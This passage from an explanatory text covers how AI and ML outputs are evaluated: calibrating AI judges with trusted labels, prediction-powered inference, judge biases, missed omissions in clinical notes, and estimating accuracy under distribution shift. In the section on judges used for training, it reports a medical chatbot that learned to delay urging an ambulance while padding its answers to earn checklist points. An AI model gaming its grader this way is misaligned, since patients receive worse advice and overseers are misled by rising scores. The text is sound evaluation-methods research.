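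Which side is right depends on whether the experts disagree about a fact or a definition. The dermatology study contains both kinds of disagreement. A biopsy can usually establish whether a lesion is basal cell carcinoma, so if the doctors disagree about that, some of them are wrong, and it makes sense to estimate how often each one errs. Their votes can still help show which cases need a biopsy, but once the result arrives, the tester should score the model against it rather than the votes.

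No biopsy can show whether a lesion has a spoke-wheel pattern. One of the four dermatologists disagreed with the other three about the visual features far more than they disagreed among themselves. Dawid and Skene's method would give that doctor high error rates. But the doctor may have been using a narrower definition, in which case those rates would measure only how much the doctor's labels differed from the majority's.

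Many tests mix factual criteria with value judgements. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models sort the HealthBench criteria, and the models classed about 70% as value judgements. Whether a reply names the right drug dose is a matter of fact, but whether it is suitably cautious depends partly on how much risk a doctor will accept. A single average over both would treat a dangerous dose and an unpopular tone as the same kind of error, so the tester should score the two groups separately.

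## Using AI judges with a small set of trusted labels

Expert panels cannot review text as fast as language models now produce it. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, describe a vendor whose software drafts notes for more than a million medical visits a week. To check this much text, developers use AI judges. An AI judge is a model that receives another system's output, a set of written criteria and any source material, such as the transcript of a visit, and returns a verdict.

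The usual name for this practice, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). The judge can score one output at a time or pick the better of two. Comparing pairs reveals small differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for 10 systems to 4,950 for 100. Single scores avoid this problem but tend to shift when the judge model changes. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys newer judges that make explicit checks before reaching a verdict. Some use tools to inspect each step an agent took as well as its final answer.

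A tester needs a judge only where checking an output takes interpretation. An ordinary program can check the arithmetic in a drug dose.

### Checking the judge against people

Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges. In 13 of them, no human expert had checked the judge's verdicts. A sound procedure, based largely on their recommendations, looks like this:

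1. Write each criterion as a separate question, such as "Does the note record the advice to seek emergency care if the chest pain returns?"
2. Fix the judge's configuration, including the model version, the full instructions, any example answers, and the rule for combining scores.
3. Draw a random sample of outputs and have several qualified people grade them without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's. Their agreed grades are the trusted labels.
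4. Run the judge on the same sample. For each criterion, count how many good outputs it passes and how many bad ones.
5. Run the judge on all the outputs and correct its pass rate for these errors.
6. Report the corrected rate with a margin of error that allows for the small number of trusted labels.

Small changes to a judge's configuration can have large effects on its verdicts. *One note in three* (2026) is an audit of three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's notes from a conversation with a patient. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, changing only the judge's instructions in that audit raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. If a vendor updates the judge's underlying model, the tester has a new judge and must repeat the check. Blinding also matters, because wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved the accuracy of experienced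 radiologists in a mammography study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite.

The counts in step 4 are necessary because overall agreement can hide a useless judge. Abou Mrad and colleagues show this with two constructed sets of 100 notes:

| | Unsafe notes common | Unsafe notes rare |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe notes | 50 | 5 |
| Unsafe notes the judge flags | 45 | 0 |
| Safe notes the judge flags | 5 | 5 |
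| Agreement with clinicians | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 0% |

Gershon and colleagues found something similar when they evaluated a decision-support system for children's doctors. The AI judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale, but when asked for a pass or fail, they passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

Even a fairly accurate judge can rank systems in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this can happen when the systems are better than the judge. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. System A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and system B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. If the judge's answers are used as the answer key, A scores 95 because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, while B shares only 5 and scores 85. A tester who knows only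 the judge's error rate can trust its ranking of two systems only if their true scores differ by more than twice that rate. For a judge that is right 95% of the time, the gap must be more than 10 percentage points.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the tester knows how often the judge passes good and bad outputs, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true pass rate:

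true pass rate = (observed pass rate − share of bad outputs passed) ÷ (share of good outputs passed − share of bad outputs passed)

This is the same calculation used to estimate true prevalence from a faulty panel's verdicts, with good outputs in place of ill patients. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good outputs, 20% of bad ones, and 76% of all outputs. The true share of good outputs is then (0.76 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or 80%. If the judge actually passes 30% of bad outputs, the true share is (0.76 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or about 77%.

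The error rates are themselves estimates, and their uncertainty can be larger than all the others combined. Suppose the judge grades 10,000 outputs. If the tester knew its error rates exactly, the margin of error on the 80% would be about 1.2 points. If the rates instead come from 200 trusted labels, with the judge passing 144 of 160 good outputs and 8 of 40 bad ones, the margin becomes 6.5 points. That is worse than ignoring the judge, since the 200 labels alone give 80% with a margin of 5.5 points. The formula uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates and leaves out the fact that people passed 80% of the sample.

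Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this uncertainty into a test of whether a system's failure rate is below a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 25%. If the system failed at exactly that rate, the judge would flag 27.5% of its outputs (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10%). The system passes if the judge flags clearly fewer than this. For a 5% risk of wrongly approving a system at the limit, the cutoff is 26.8% if the judge's error rates are known exactly, and 23.5% if they are estimated from the 200 labels. The judge in the example flags 24%, so the system would pass under the first cutoff but not the second.

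A tester with few labels can also estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) do this while limiting the error rates to plausible ranges based on the trusted labels. Their method is slightly biased but gives more stable results. It reduced the mean squared error by up to 9% compared with simpler methods, and by up to 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence.

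The Rogan–Gladen formula is most useful when the error rates come from a large earlier study, or when the share of bad outputs in the labelled sample differs from the share in the full set. In both cases the tester must assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new outputs, but those rates can differ between systems.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need the judge's separate error rates. It uses the trusted labels to measure how far the judge's pass rate is off on average, then corrects the rate for all outputs by that amount:

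estimate = judge's pass rate on all outputs + (people's pass rate − judge's pass rate on the labelled outputs)

Suppose the judge passes 86% of 10,000 outputs. On 200 others that people have also graded, it passes 84% and people pass 78%. The judge's pass rate is 6 points too high on those 200, so we subtract 6 points from 86% and estimate that people would pass 80% of the 10,000.

The estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is, as long as the labelled outputs are a random sample from the same source as the rest. If people graded only the outputs the judge flagged, they would never see the bad ones it passed.

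The margin of error depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual outputs. Suppose that of the 200 outputs, the judge passed 18 that people failed and failed 6 that people passed.

| Method | Estimated pass rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 86% | 0.7 points, but with an unknown bias |
| 200 trusted labels alone | 78% | 5.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 80% | 4.8 points |
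| Tuned version | 79.4% | 4.5 points |

The tuned version starts from the people's pass rate and adds only part of the judge's information:

estimate = people's pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on all outputs − judge's pass rate on the labelled outputs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The tester can calculate the best value, about 0.69 here, from the labelled sample. With enough labels to estimate λ well, a poor judge does no harm because λ falls towards 0.

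### How many labels a judge can save

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule of thumb for planning. If the judge grades many more outputs than people do, the share of labels it saves is roughly the squared correlation between its verdicts and theirs. For pass-or-fail verdicts, let π be the share of outputs that are bad and f the share that the judge flags:

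squared correlation = (π × (sensitivity − f))² ÷ (π × (1 − π) × f × (1 − f))

In the example with 10,000 outputs, the squared correlation is 0.39, so the judge reduces the number of labels needed by almost two-fifths. The reduction is smaller when failures are rare. Suppose 2% of outputs are bad, and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The judge is right 95% of the time, but the squared correlation is only 0.23 because most of its flags are false alarms.

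Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge's grades are correct no more often than the tested system's answers, the judge can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed. This limit holds even if the judge grades unlimited outputs, because the squared correlation between its grades and the true grades cannot exceed one half in this case.

For example, suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge makes 10 mistakes in grading them. In the best case, the judge flags all 10 wrong answers but also flags 10 right ones, so half of its flags are wrong. The squared correlation between the judge's grades and the correct grades is then 0.44, which makes 200 labels with the judge about as informative as 360 without it. Any other mix of 10 mistakes gives a lower figure.

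The limit is least restrictive when grading is much easier than the task itself, or when a strong model grades a weak one. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades could in principle reduce the number of labels needed to a quarter. The limit matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge.

The actual savings in labels are usually smaller. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible savings on a set of multiple-choice exam questions and a chatbot benchmark. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 graded a much weaker one. In earlier studies they reviewed, the judge seldom added the equivalent of more than 50% extra labels. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, report that even the tuned method's gains are often negligible. They attribute this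 to judges that are informative about some outputs and misleading about others, since the two effects can cancel out in a single average. They recommend using a judge's verdicts only for the kinds of output where the labels show that the verdicts help.

To compare two systems, an evaluator needs to know how well the judge predicts the difference between them. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that the right measure is the squared correlation between the differences in human scores and the differences in judge scores on the same inputs. They tested this approach on six machine-translation datasets. A judge whose scores are negatively correlated with human scores can still reduce the number of human labels needed, because the correction can reverse its scores.

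### Biases that more comparisons cannot reveal

Many AI judges favour long or neatly formatted answers. In tests reported in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini picked the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time, and did the same for answers with formatting such as headings and bullet points. It marked down obvious padding, so it was not simply rewarding length.

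A natural solution is to estimate the effect of length from the judge's own comparisons and subtract it. Xu and colleagues prove that this cannot work without a further assumption. In the usual statistical model, the chance that the judge prefers answer A to answer B depends on:

(quality of A − quality of B) + c × (length of A − length of B) + position effect

Here c is the judge's preference for length. If we add 2 × length to every answer's quality and reduce c by 2, all the predicted verdicts stay the same. The comparisons therefore fit equally well whether long answers are better or the judge just likes them. In 48 sets of real verdicts, making 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about which explanation was true.

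Software meant to remove length bias relies on an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. Correcting for length helped on a benchmark of deliberately misleading answers, where an answer's appearance doesn't match its quality. It did harm on two other benchmarks, where length and quality were related, because it removed real differences in quality.

A preference for whichever answer comes first is easier to measure, because the tester can show the same pair in both orders. The tester can measure a preference for length in a similar way, by writing a short and a long version of each answer with the same content. Xu and colleagues propose applying the correction only if it improves agreement with a small set of trusted labels. With at least ten labelled items, this check never let through a harmful correction in their tests, although the true rate of such failures could be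 as high as 6%.

The bias varied greatly among the fifteen judges tested. With the correction, five cheap but competent judges found 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers, while the strongest models gained nothing. A tester should therefore measure the bias of the particular judge on the particular task.

### Panels of judges

As with a panel of experts, combining several judges helps only with errors that they do not share. Models from different companies can still share errors, since they may have learned from similar text. In the children's medicine evaluation by Gershon and colleagues, the judges agreed with one another more than with physicians, and panels of different models matched the physicians no better than the best single judge did. Letting judges discuss a case can reduce accuracy if they settle on the same wrong answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that people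 also review a random sample of the cases on which the judges agree.

Each extra judge also makes the panel harder to calibrate. Seven pass-or-fail judges can produce 128 patterns of verdicts, so 200 trusted labels provide fewer than two examples per pattern on average. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared a method that learns a separate correction for each pattern with simpler ones, such as a weighted average. The simpler methods had lower errors in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and label budget, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. With enough labels, the pattern-by-pattern method did better on artificial data in which the meaning of one judge's verdict depended on the others. With a few hundred labels, it is usually safer to combine the panel's verdicts by a simple rule and then correct the result as if it came from a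 single judge.

### Omissions and other things judges miss

An AI judge can compare a wrong statement with the source, but an omission gives it no statement to compare. Omissions are common in notes written by AI scribes. They made up 54–86% of all errors in three published audits cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026).

Fox and colleagues needed notes with known gaps to test whether judges notice omissions. Existing collections pair each consultation with a clinician's note, but all 98 notes they checked differed from the transcript in at least one important way. They therefore built their own references from the transcripts and made 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct note and a copy containing one error. They removed a fact from 298 of the copies and added or changed something in the other 202.

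They tried eight simple judges that differed in their criteria, the form of their answers, and whether they graded each note once or eight times. They first measured how often each judge gave the faulty note a lower score than its correct version, counting ties as half, so that guessing would get 50%. The judges got 79–94% when the fault was added or altered content, but only 50–63% when it was an omission.

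Judging is harder in real use because the judge sees only one version of the note. The table compares some of the eight designs with two methods that list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note contains each one.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flags | Correct notes that it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge giving scores | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best simple judge answering yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
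| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| All facts checked within one request | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The yes-or-no judge seems to find the most omissions, but it also flags a third of the correct notes. Checking individual facts gives a limited improvement, and even the best usable method misses more than 60% of the omissions. None of the methods could reliably detect when a fact was omitted from one section but mentioned elsewhere in the note, such as a finding that was missing from the examination section but referred to in the conclusion.

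The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of listing facts. Fox and colleagues ran the eight simple judges without letting the model reason first, while the one-request method could reason. They also chose the flagging rules for the two fact-checking methods after seeing the data. The lead researcher works for Composo, a company that runs such judges. One of the simple designs did better with a Gemini model, flagging about 20% of omissions and at most 4% of correct notes. Both families of models generally had difficulty with omissions.

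*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could identify chatbot answers that left out information a patient needed. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers. Adding worked examples and instructions to look for gaps made the models flag more answers but did not help them tell complete answers from incomplete ones. When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time.

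One combination in that study had much higher AUROCs, from 0.85 to 0.93, but DeLucia and colleagues rightly excluded it. GPT-4.1 had produced the reference labels for that dataset by applying a checklist written by clinicians. The judges used the same checklist, so their high scores mostly showed that AI models apply a checklist in similar ways.

People also miss omissions. In a study by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewing messages drafted by AI caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, about the same rate as for factual errors. Trusted labels for completeness should therefore come from people who check the output against a list of facts, since a quick read-through would miss many of the same omissions.

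### When more than one rating is defensible

Some criteria, such as whether a reply is helpful or a comment is toxic, are value judgements and may have several reasonable answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual way of checking a judge can go badly wrong on such criteria.

Suppose ten people rate whether a comment is toxic. Three think only "yes" is reasonable, three think only "no" is reasonable, and four would accept either, but everyone must choose one. If the four undecided people choose "no", the vote is seven to three and the official label is "not toxic". An AI judge that answers "yes" is then marked wrong, although seven of the ten people would have accepted its answer. Another judge might get a high score only because it decides doubtful cases the same way the raters do.

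Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. In the example, seven people would accept "yes" and seven would accept "no", so the record shows that the case is ambiguous. When they had five commercial models rate online comments for toxicity, the usual approach selected a judge that performed up to 34% worse than the one their approach selected.

For a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" option gives the same information, provided that raters know to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Someone still has to set a policy for the ambiguous cases. A website might remove a comment if at least half of raters would accept calling it toxic, or only if most would reject calling it harmless. A different policy may lead to a different choice of judge.

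Prediction-powered inference does not solve this problem, because it corrects the judge towards the labels people supplied. If those labels depend on how people answered when forced to choose, the corrected estimate will too. For criteria with several defensible answers, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reporting where the judge falls within the range of clinicians' ratings, and whether a different defensible label would change the conclusion.

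### Judges that select or train the system

Developers often use a judge to improve a system as well as to measure it. They may try twenty versions of a prompt and keep the one the judge scores highest, or use the judge's verdicts as rewards in training. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that the judge is then part of the change being tested, so its scores cannot be the only evidence that the change worked.

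For example, an AI scribe might leave out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge misses the omission, the note passes. A team that keeps the highest-scoring prompt may choose one that omits such advice more often, while the scores continue to rise.

This also invalidates corrections based on old error rates. If 80% of the system's outputs are good, the earlier judge, which passes 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, passes 76% overall. Suppose training against the judge replaces the kinds of error it detects with kinds it misses, so that the share of good outputs stays at 80% but the judge now passes 60% of the bad ones. Its overall pass rate rises to 84%, and the Rogan–Gladen formula with the old error rates gives an estimate of 91% good outputs. The system appears to have improved by 11 points, although it has not improved. Prediction-powered inference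 would still give the right answer on average, but only with new human labels for the changed system's outputs.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which a medical chatbot earned points for each item on a checklist. It learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and make up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate by physicians' criteria that were not used in training. Abou Mrad and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to one judge but by 13.1 points according to a judge from a different model family. The same prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Neither experiment measured harm to patients.

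Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the changed system with the one it would replace on a sealed set of cases that nobody used during development. The assessors should not have helped build the judge or choose the new version, and should not know which system produced which output. The team should decide in advance what result would justify the change. This comparison and a closely watched release may be enough for a small change that is easy to reverse. Abou Mrad and colleagues call for a trial in normal clinical work if the change is far-reaching and could cause serious harm.

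These are proposals, and their cost and benefits still need testing. A sealed set also becomes less useful when it is reused. If a team sees the results, revises the system and runs the same cases again, it starts to select versions that suit those cases, so it needs new cases for the release decision.

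## Estimating accuracy when no labels come back from use

A clinic that has just adopted an X-ray model may produce thousands of images a month without getting a reliable label for any of them. Its tester has the hospital's old labelled cases, the clinic's unlabelled ones, and the model's output on both. The tester cannot correct an AI judge's errors, because that requires at least a few trusted labels from the new data. Several methods will still produce an accuracy figure, but they all rely on assumptions about what has changed, which the unlabelled data cannot confirm.

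### What unlabelled data cannot determine

Suppose 100 of the clinic's 1,000 images show a faint shadow, and the model raises an alarm for every one. At the hospital, 80% of such shadows were pneumonia. If that is also true at the clinic, 80 of the alarms are right. But if many local people have had tuberculosis, most of the shadows may be old scars, and perhaps only 10 of the alarms are right. The model's overall accuracy would then be seven percentage points lower than in the first case. The images, the alarms and the model's confidence would be the same in both cases, so the tester could not work out from them which case applies to the clinic.

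Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this limit is general. Even with perfect knowledge of the old data and unlimited new inputs, a tester can work out the accuracy of every possible model only if assumptions about the shift rule out all but one p(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input. Suppose two versions of p(y|x), A and B, fit everything the tester knows but differ for some inputs. A model that gives, for each of those inputs, an answer more likely under A than under B is more accurate under A, so the tester's information does not determine its accuracy. Estimating accuracy for every possible model is therefore as hard as finding the best possible model for the new data.

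Assuming either covariate shift or label shift would be enough to determine an accuracy estimate, but the two assumptions can give different estimates. Garg and colleagues show this with two overlapping bell curves, and the clinic is a simpler example. Suppose the model raises an alarm whenever it detects a shadow, and nothing else in the image matters. Among 1,000 hospital patients, it raised 340 alarms, of which 270 were right, and it missed 30 ill patients among the other 660. At the clinic, it raises 140 alarms per 1,000 patients.

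Under covariate shift, a shadow is as likely to indicate illness as it was at the hospital, so 79% of the alarms are right. Under label shift, ill and healthy patients each look the same as before, but the proportion who are ill has changed. The formula for recovering prevalence from a faulty panel's verdicts then gives (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.90 − 1), or 5%.

| Per 1,000 clinic patients | Covariate shift | Label shift |
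|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 140 | 140 |
| Alarms that are right | 111 (79%) | 45 (32%) |
| Ill patients missed | 39 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 93% | 90% |

Both columns fit the available data perfectly. Their accuracy figures are close, but a nurse who acts on the alarms would be right four times in five in one and one time in three in the other.

Because of a sign error in their proof, Garg and colleagues state that the two assumptions imply different error rates for every model. The rates can be equal, for example when the two classes were equally common in the old data and the model divides them exactly halfway between the two curves. Their broader conclusion that no method can work for every kind of shift still holds, because it requires only one example where the rates differ.

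### Reweighting the old cases

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. It makes the old labelled cases resemble the new ones by giving more weight to inputs that have become more common:

weight = p(x) in the new data ÷ p(x) in the old data

estimated error rate = total weight of the old cases the model got wrong ÷ number of old cases

Images with a shadow fell from 340 per 1,000 at the hospital to 140 at the clinic, so each hospital image with a shadow gets a weight of 140 ÷ 340, or 0.41. Images without a shadow rose from 660 to 860 and get a weight of 1.30. At the hospital, the model made 70 false alarms on images with a shadow and missed 30 ill patients whose images had none. The estimated error rate at the clinic is therefore (70 × 0.41 + 30 × 1.30) ÷ 1,000, or 6.8%, which gives the 93% accuracy in the table. Under label shift, the tester instead weights images by whether the patient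 is ill. Images of ill patients get a weight of 50 ÷ 300 and images of healthy patients get 950 ÷ 700, which gives an estimated error rate of 10%.

Real inputs have too many features for the tester to set weights by counting. The tester can instead train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier trained on equal numbers of each and gives an old input an 80% chance of being new, that input gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4.

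The method can fail even if covariate shift is the right assumption. If the old data contain no children, no set of weights can represent the clinic's children. If they contain only a few, those few may dominate the estimate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 old cases have a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 0.5. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative:

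effective number of cases = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

The estimate here is about as uncertain as one from 39 labelled cases. Testers often cap the largest weights to make the estimate more stable, but the weighted cases then no longer match the new data.

### Using the model's own confidence

Most classifiers assign a probability to each possible answer, and the highest is the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated, answers with an average confidence of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time.

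Neural networks are often overconfident, so developers adjust their probabilities using validation data, which are labelled cases kept out of training. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities. If two answers have raw scores of 2 and 0, the model's confidence in the first is 88%. Setting T to 2 lowers this to 73%. The model still chooses the same answer, so its accuracy does not change.

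The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence on the new inputs. This estimate is correct if the model is calibrated on those inputs, but a model calibrated on old data may not be calibrated on new data. In one of Garg and colleagues' tests, on satellite images, average confidence differed from the true accuracy by 34 percentage points before temperature scaling and by 13 points afterwards.

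#### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues propose counting how many answers fall below a confidence threshold:

1. Measure the model's error rate on the validation data. Suppose it gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, or 10%.
2. Set the threshold so that 10% of the validation cases have a lower confidence.
3. Count the share of new cases below the same threshold. If it is 18%, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

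The 100 validation cases below the threshold may not all be errors. For example, 60 might be errors and 40 might be correct answers. The other 40 errors then lie above the threshold, so the total below it still equals the total number of errors. On new data, the estimate is correct only if the number of correct answers below the threshold still equals the number of errors above it.

The method can overestimate accuracy when the model makes confident errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new images come from a machine that leaves a bright mark, which the model confidently mistakes for pneumonia in 150 of them. None of the 200 falls below the threshold. The other 800 images resemble the old ones, so 80 fall below the threshold and the model gets 80 wrong. Only 8% of all cases are below the threshold, so the estimated accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. But 230 answers are wrong, so the true accuracy falls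 from 90% to 77%.

The method works well on many standard tests. On altered and re-collected versions of the image collections CIFAR and ImageNet, the best variant's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 to 4.9 points. But the average error was 6.6 to 18.3 points when the new images showed unfamiliar subtypes of known categories, as when a model trained on some dog breeds is tested on others. Garg and colleagues prove that the method is accurate in a simple mathematical model where only the strength of a misleading clue changes. In the same model, it can overestimate accuracy if the range of an informative feature shrinks.

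#### Radar detectors that stay confident as they get worse

Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, found much larger errors in the estimates. They used 71 recordings of radar echoes at sea, made within three days as the waves changed. They trained eight detectors on one recording each and tested every detector on the other 70. When the task was to decide whether an echo contained a target, the error rate estimated from average confidence was off by an average of 32 percentage points, and the estimate from thresholded confidence was off by 27. These averages weight each range of true error rates equally, so rare but severe failures count for more than in an ordinary average. In the worst conditions, both methods greatly underestimated the detectors' error rates.

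Suppose half the echoes in the training data contained a target. In rough seas, the detector reports a target in 90 of 100 echoes and no target in the other 10, always with 99% confidence. Its average confidence implies an error rate of 1%. But if half the echoes still contain a target, at least 40 of the 90 reported targets must be false.

Zang and colleagues' method uses this fact. It pairs the detector's probabilities with a set of labels in the same proportions as the training data, choosing the pairing with the smallest total mismatch. The average mismatch, about 40% in this example, is the estimated error rate. In their tests, the method's estimates were off by 3.8 points, and those from a version with a threshold were off by 2.2.

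The improvement depends on the assumption that the share of echoes containing targets stays the same. If 90% of the echoes actually contained targets, the method would estimate an error rate of 40% even for an almost perfect detector. The assumption is more plausible for the fixed buoys in the recordings than for passing ships.

#### Separate thresholds for each class

A single threshold can also hide differences between classes. A model trained on many healthy patients and few ill ones tends to be overconfident when it predicts "healthy" and underconfident when it predicts "ill". Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues therefore calibrate each predicted class separately in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026). For thresholded confidence, this means setting one threshold for "healthy" and another for "ill". Across three image classification tasks, separate thresholds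 reduced the method's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 points.

Separate calibration also helps to estimate the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

F1 is useful when the condition is rare. A screening model with 50% precision and 90% sensitivity has an F1 of 0.64, even if its accuracy is 90%.

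Calibrating each class separately reduced the error in estimated F1 from 21 to 14 points and the error in estimated precision from 31 to 27 points, averaged over several confidence methods. These errors are still too large for most decisions. The researchers recommend checking precision on a modest labelled sample if the condition is very rare or its prevalence has changed. They designed the method for changes in equipment, such as a new scanner, and advise users to check that the patient population and the label definitions have stayed the same.

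### Comparing several models' answers

If two models give different answers to the same question, at least one is wrong. A simple way to estimate a model's error rate is therefore to measure how often it disagrees with a second model trained in the same way. But Zang and colleagues point out that two such models tend to make the same mistakes, which the disagreement rate doesn't count.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use agreement that does not require the models' errors to be independent. They compared hundreds of neural networks on old and new data. In many cases, a network's accuracy on the new data followed a straight line when plotted against its accuracy on the old data. Whenever this happened, the agreement between pairs of networks followed nearly the same line. A tester can draw the agreement line without labels and use it to predict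 accuracy:

1. Collect several neural networks trained for the same task.
2. For each pair, measure how often they agree on the old data and on the new data.
3. Convert these shares with the probit function, which makes the relationship straighter. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 95% into 1.645.
4. Fit a line to the converted shares.
5. Convert each network's accuracy on the old data, read the new value off the line, and convert it back into a percentage.

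For a re-collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. An accuracy of 95% on the original photographs converts to 1.645, so the line gives 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205 for the re-collected ones, which converts back to 88.6%. The line through the networks' real accuracies gives 87.9%.

A refined version of this method, which also uses each network's own agreement with the others, had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 points on the eight shifts where agreement followed a line. On images of cancer tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras, where agreement did not follow a line, the errors were about 5 points. Checking whether the points form a line is therefore useful, and it needs no labels. Saved versions of a network from one training run can work almost as well as many separately trained networks. Agreement and accuracy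 shared the same line only for neural networks, not for other models such as random forests.

Even a perfectly straight line does not rule out concept shift. If every network mistakes the shadows of old tuberculosis scars for pneumonia, the networks will agree as often as they would if the shadows were pneumonia. The line will therefore be the same even though the networks are less accurate.

#### A foundation model as a second opinion

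A foundation model, trained on broad data for many purposes, may make different mistakes from a specialised model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a foundation model that matches images with written descriptions. The method adjusts CLIP's confidence to a scale similar to the tested model's, then averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident. It scores how closely the tested model's probabilities match this average, and applies a threshold chosen on the validation data.

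Across 18 sets of tests, the new method's average error was 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the best existing method. It had the lowest error on only six of the 18. On re-collected CIFAR-10 photographs, its error was 2.1 points, compared with 7.0 for the best existing method. But on handwritten digits its error was 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for simple average confidence.

Treating CLIP's answers as the truth gave an average error of 10.3 points, so a foundation model is a poor substitute for labels. With random answers in place of CLIP's, the full method's error rose only to 8.1 points. Good answers from a second model reduced the error by only about a point and a half.

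### Telling changes in people from faults in the data

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when a tester assumes the wrong kind of change. Their example was a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music streaming service. They simulated two changes that both reduce customers' recorded listening activity.

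In the first simulation, more customers really did listen less. In the second, a data join broke. A join combines records from different tables, such as a list of customers and a log of songs played. When it fails, the system can record zero activity for people who are still listening. The researchers set activity to zero for a random half of the customers, then compared the estimated F1 score with the true one.

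| Average error in estimated F1 | Assuming F1 has not changed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changed | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join broke | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting handled the change in behaviour well because customers with little activity were still about as likely to cancel as before. When the join broke, the method gave extra weight to customers in the older data with zero activity, many of whom really had lost interest. But many of the customers whose activity was now recorded as zero were active listeners with no plans to cancel. The likelihood of cancelling given zero recorded activity had changed, which is concept shift in the recorded data, even though nobody's behaviour had changed.

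Optimal transport pairs new records with old ones to minimize the total distance between them, then gives each new record the label of its match. It therefore assumes that the recorded values have changed but the outcomes have not, as happens when a database join breaks. When customers actually listen less, it pairs many of them with old records of active customers who stayed, so it misses the rise in cancellations.

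Neither method worked when both changes happened together. Assuming that F1 had stayed the same gave the smallest error, perhaps because one change raised the score and the other lowered it.

#### Reproducing the change on old data

Leest and colleagues' own method uses records of how the system produced its data, such as whether each join succeeded and when each value was last updated:

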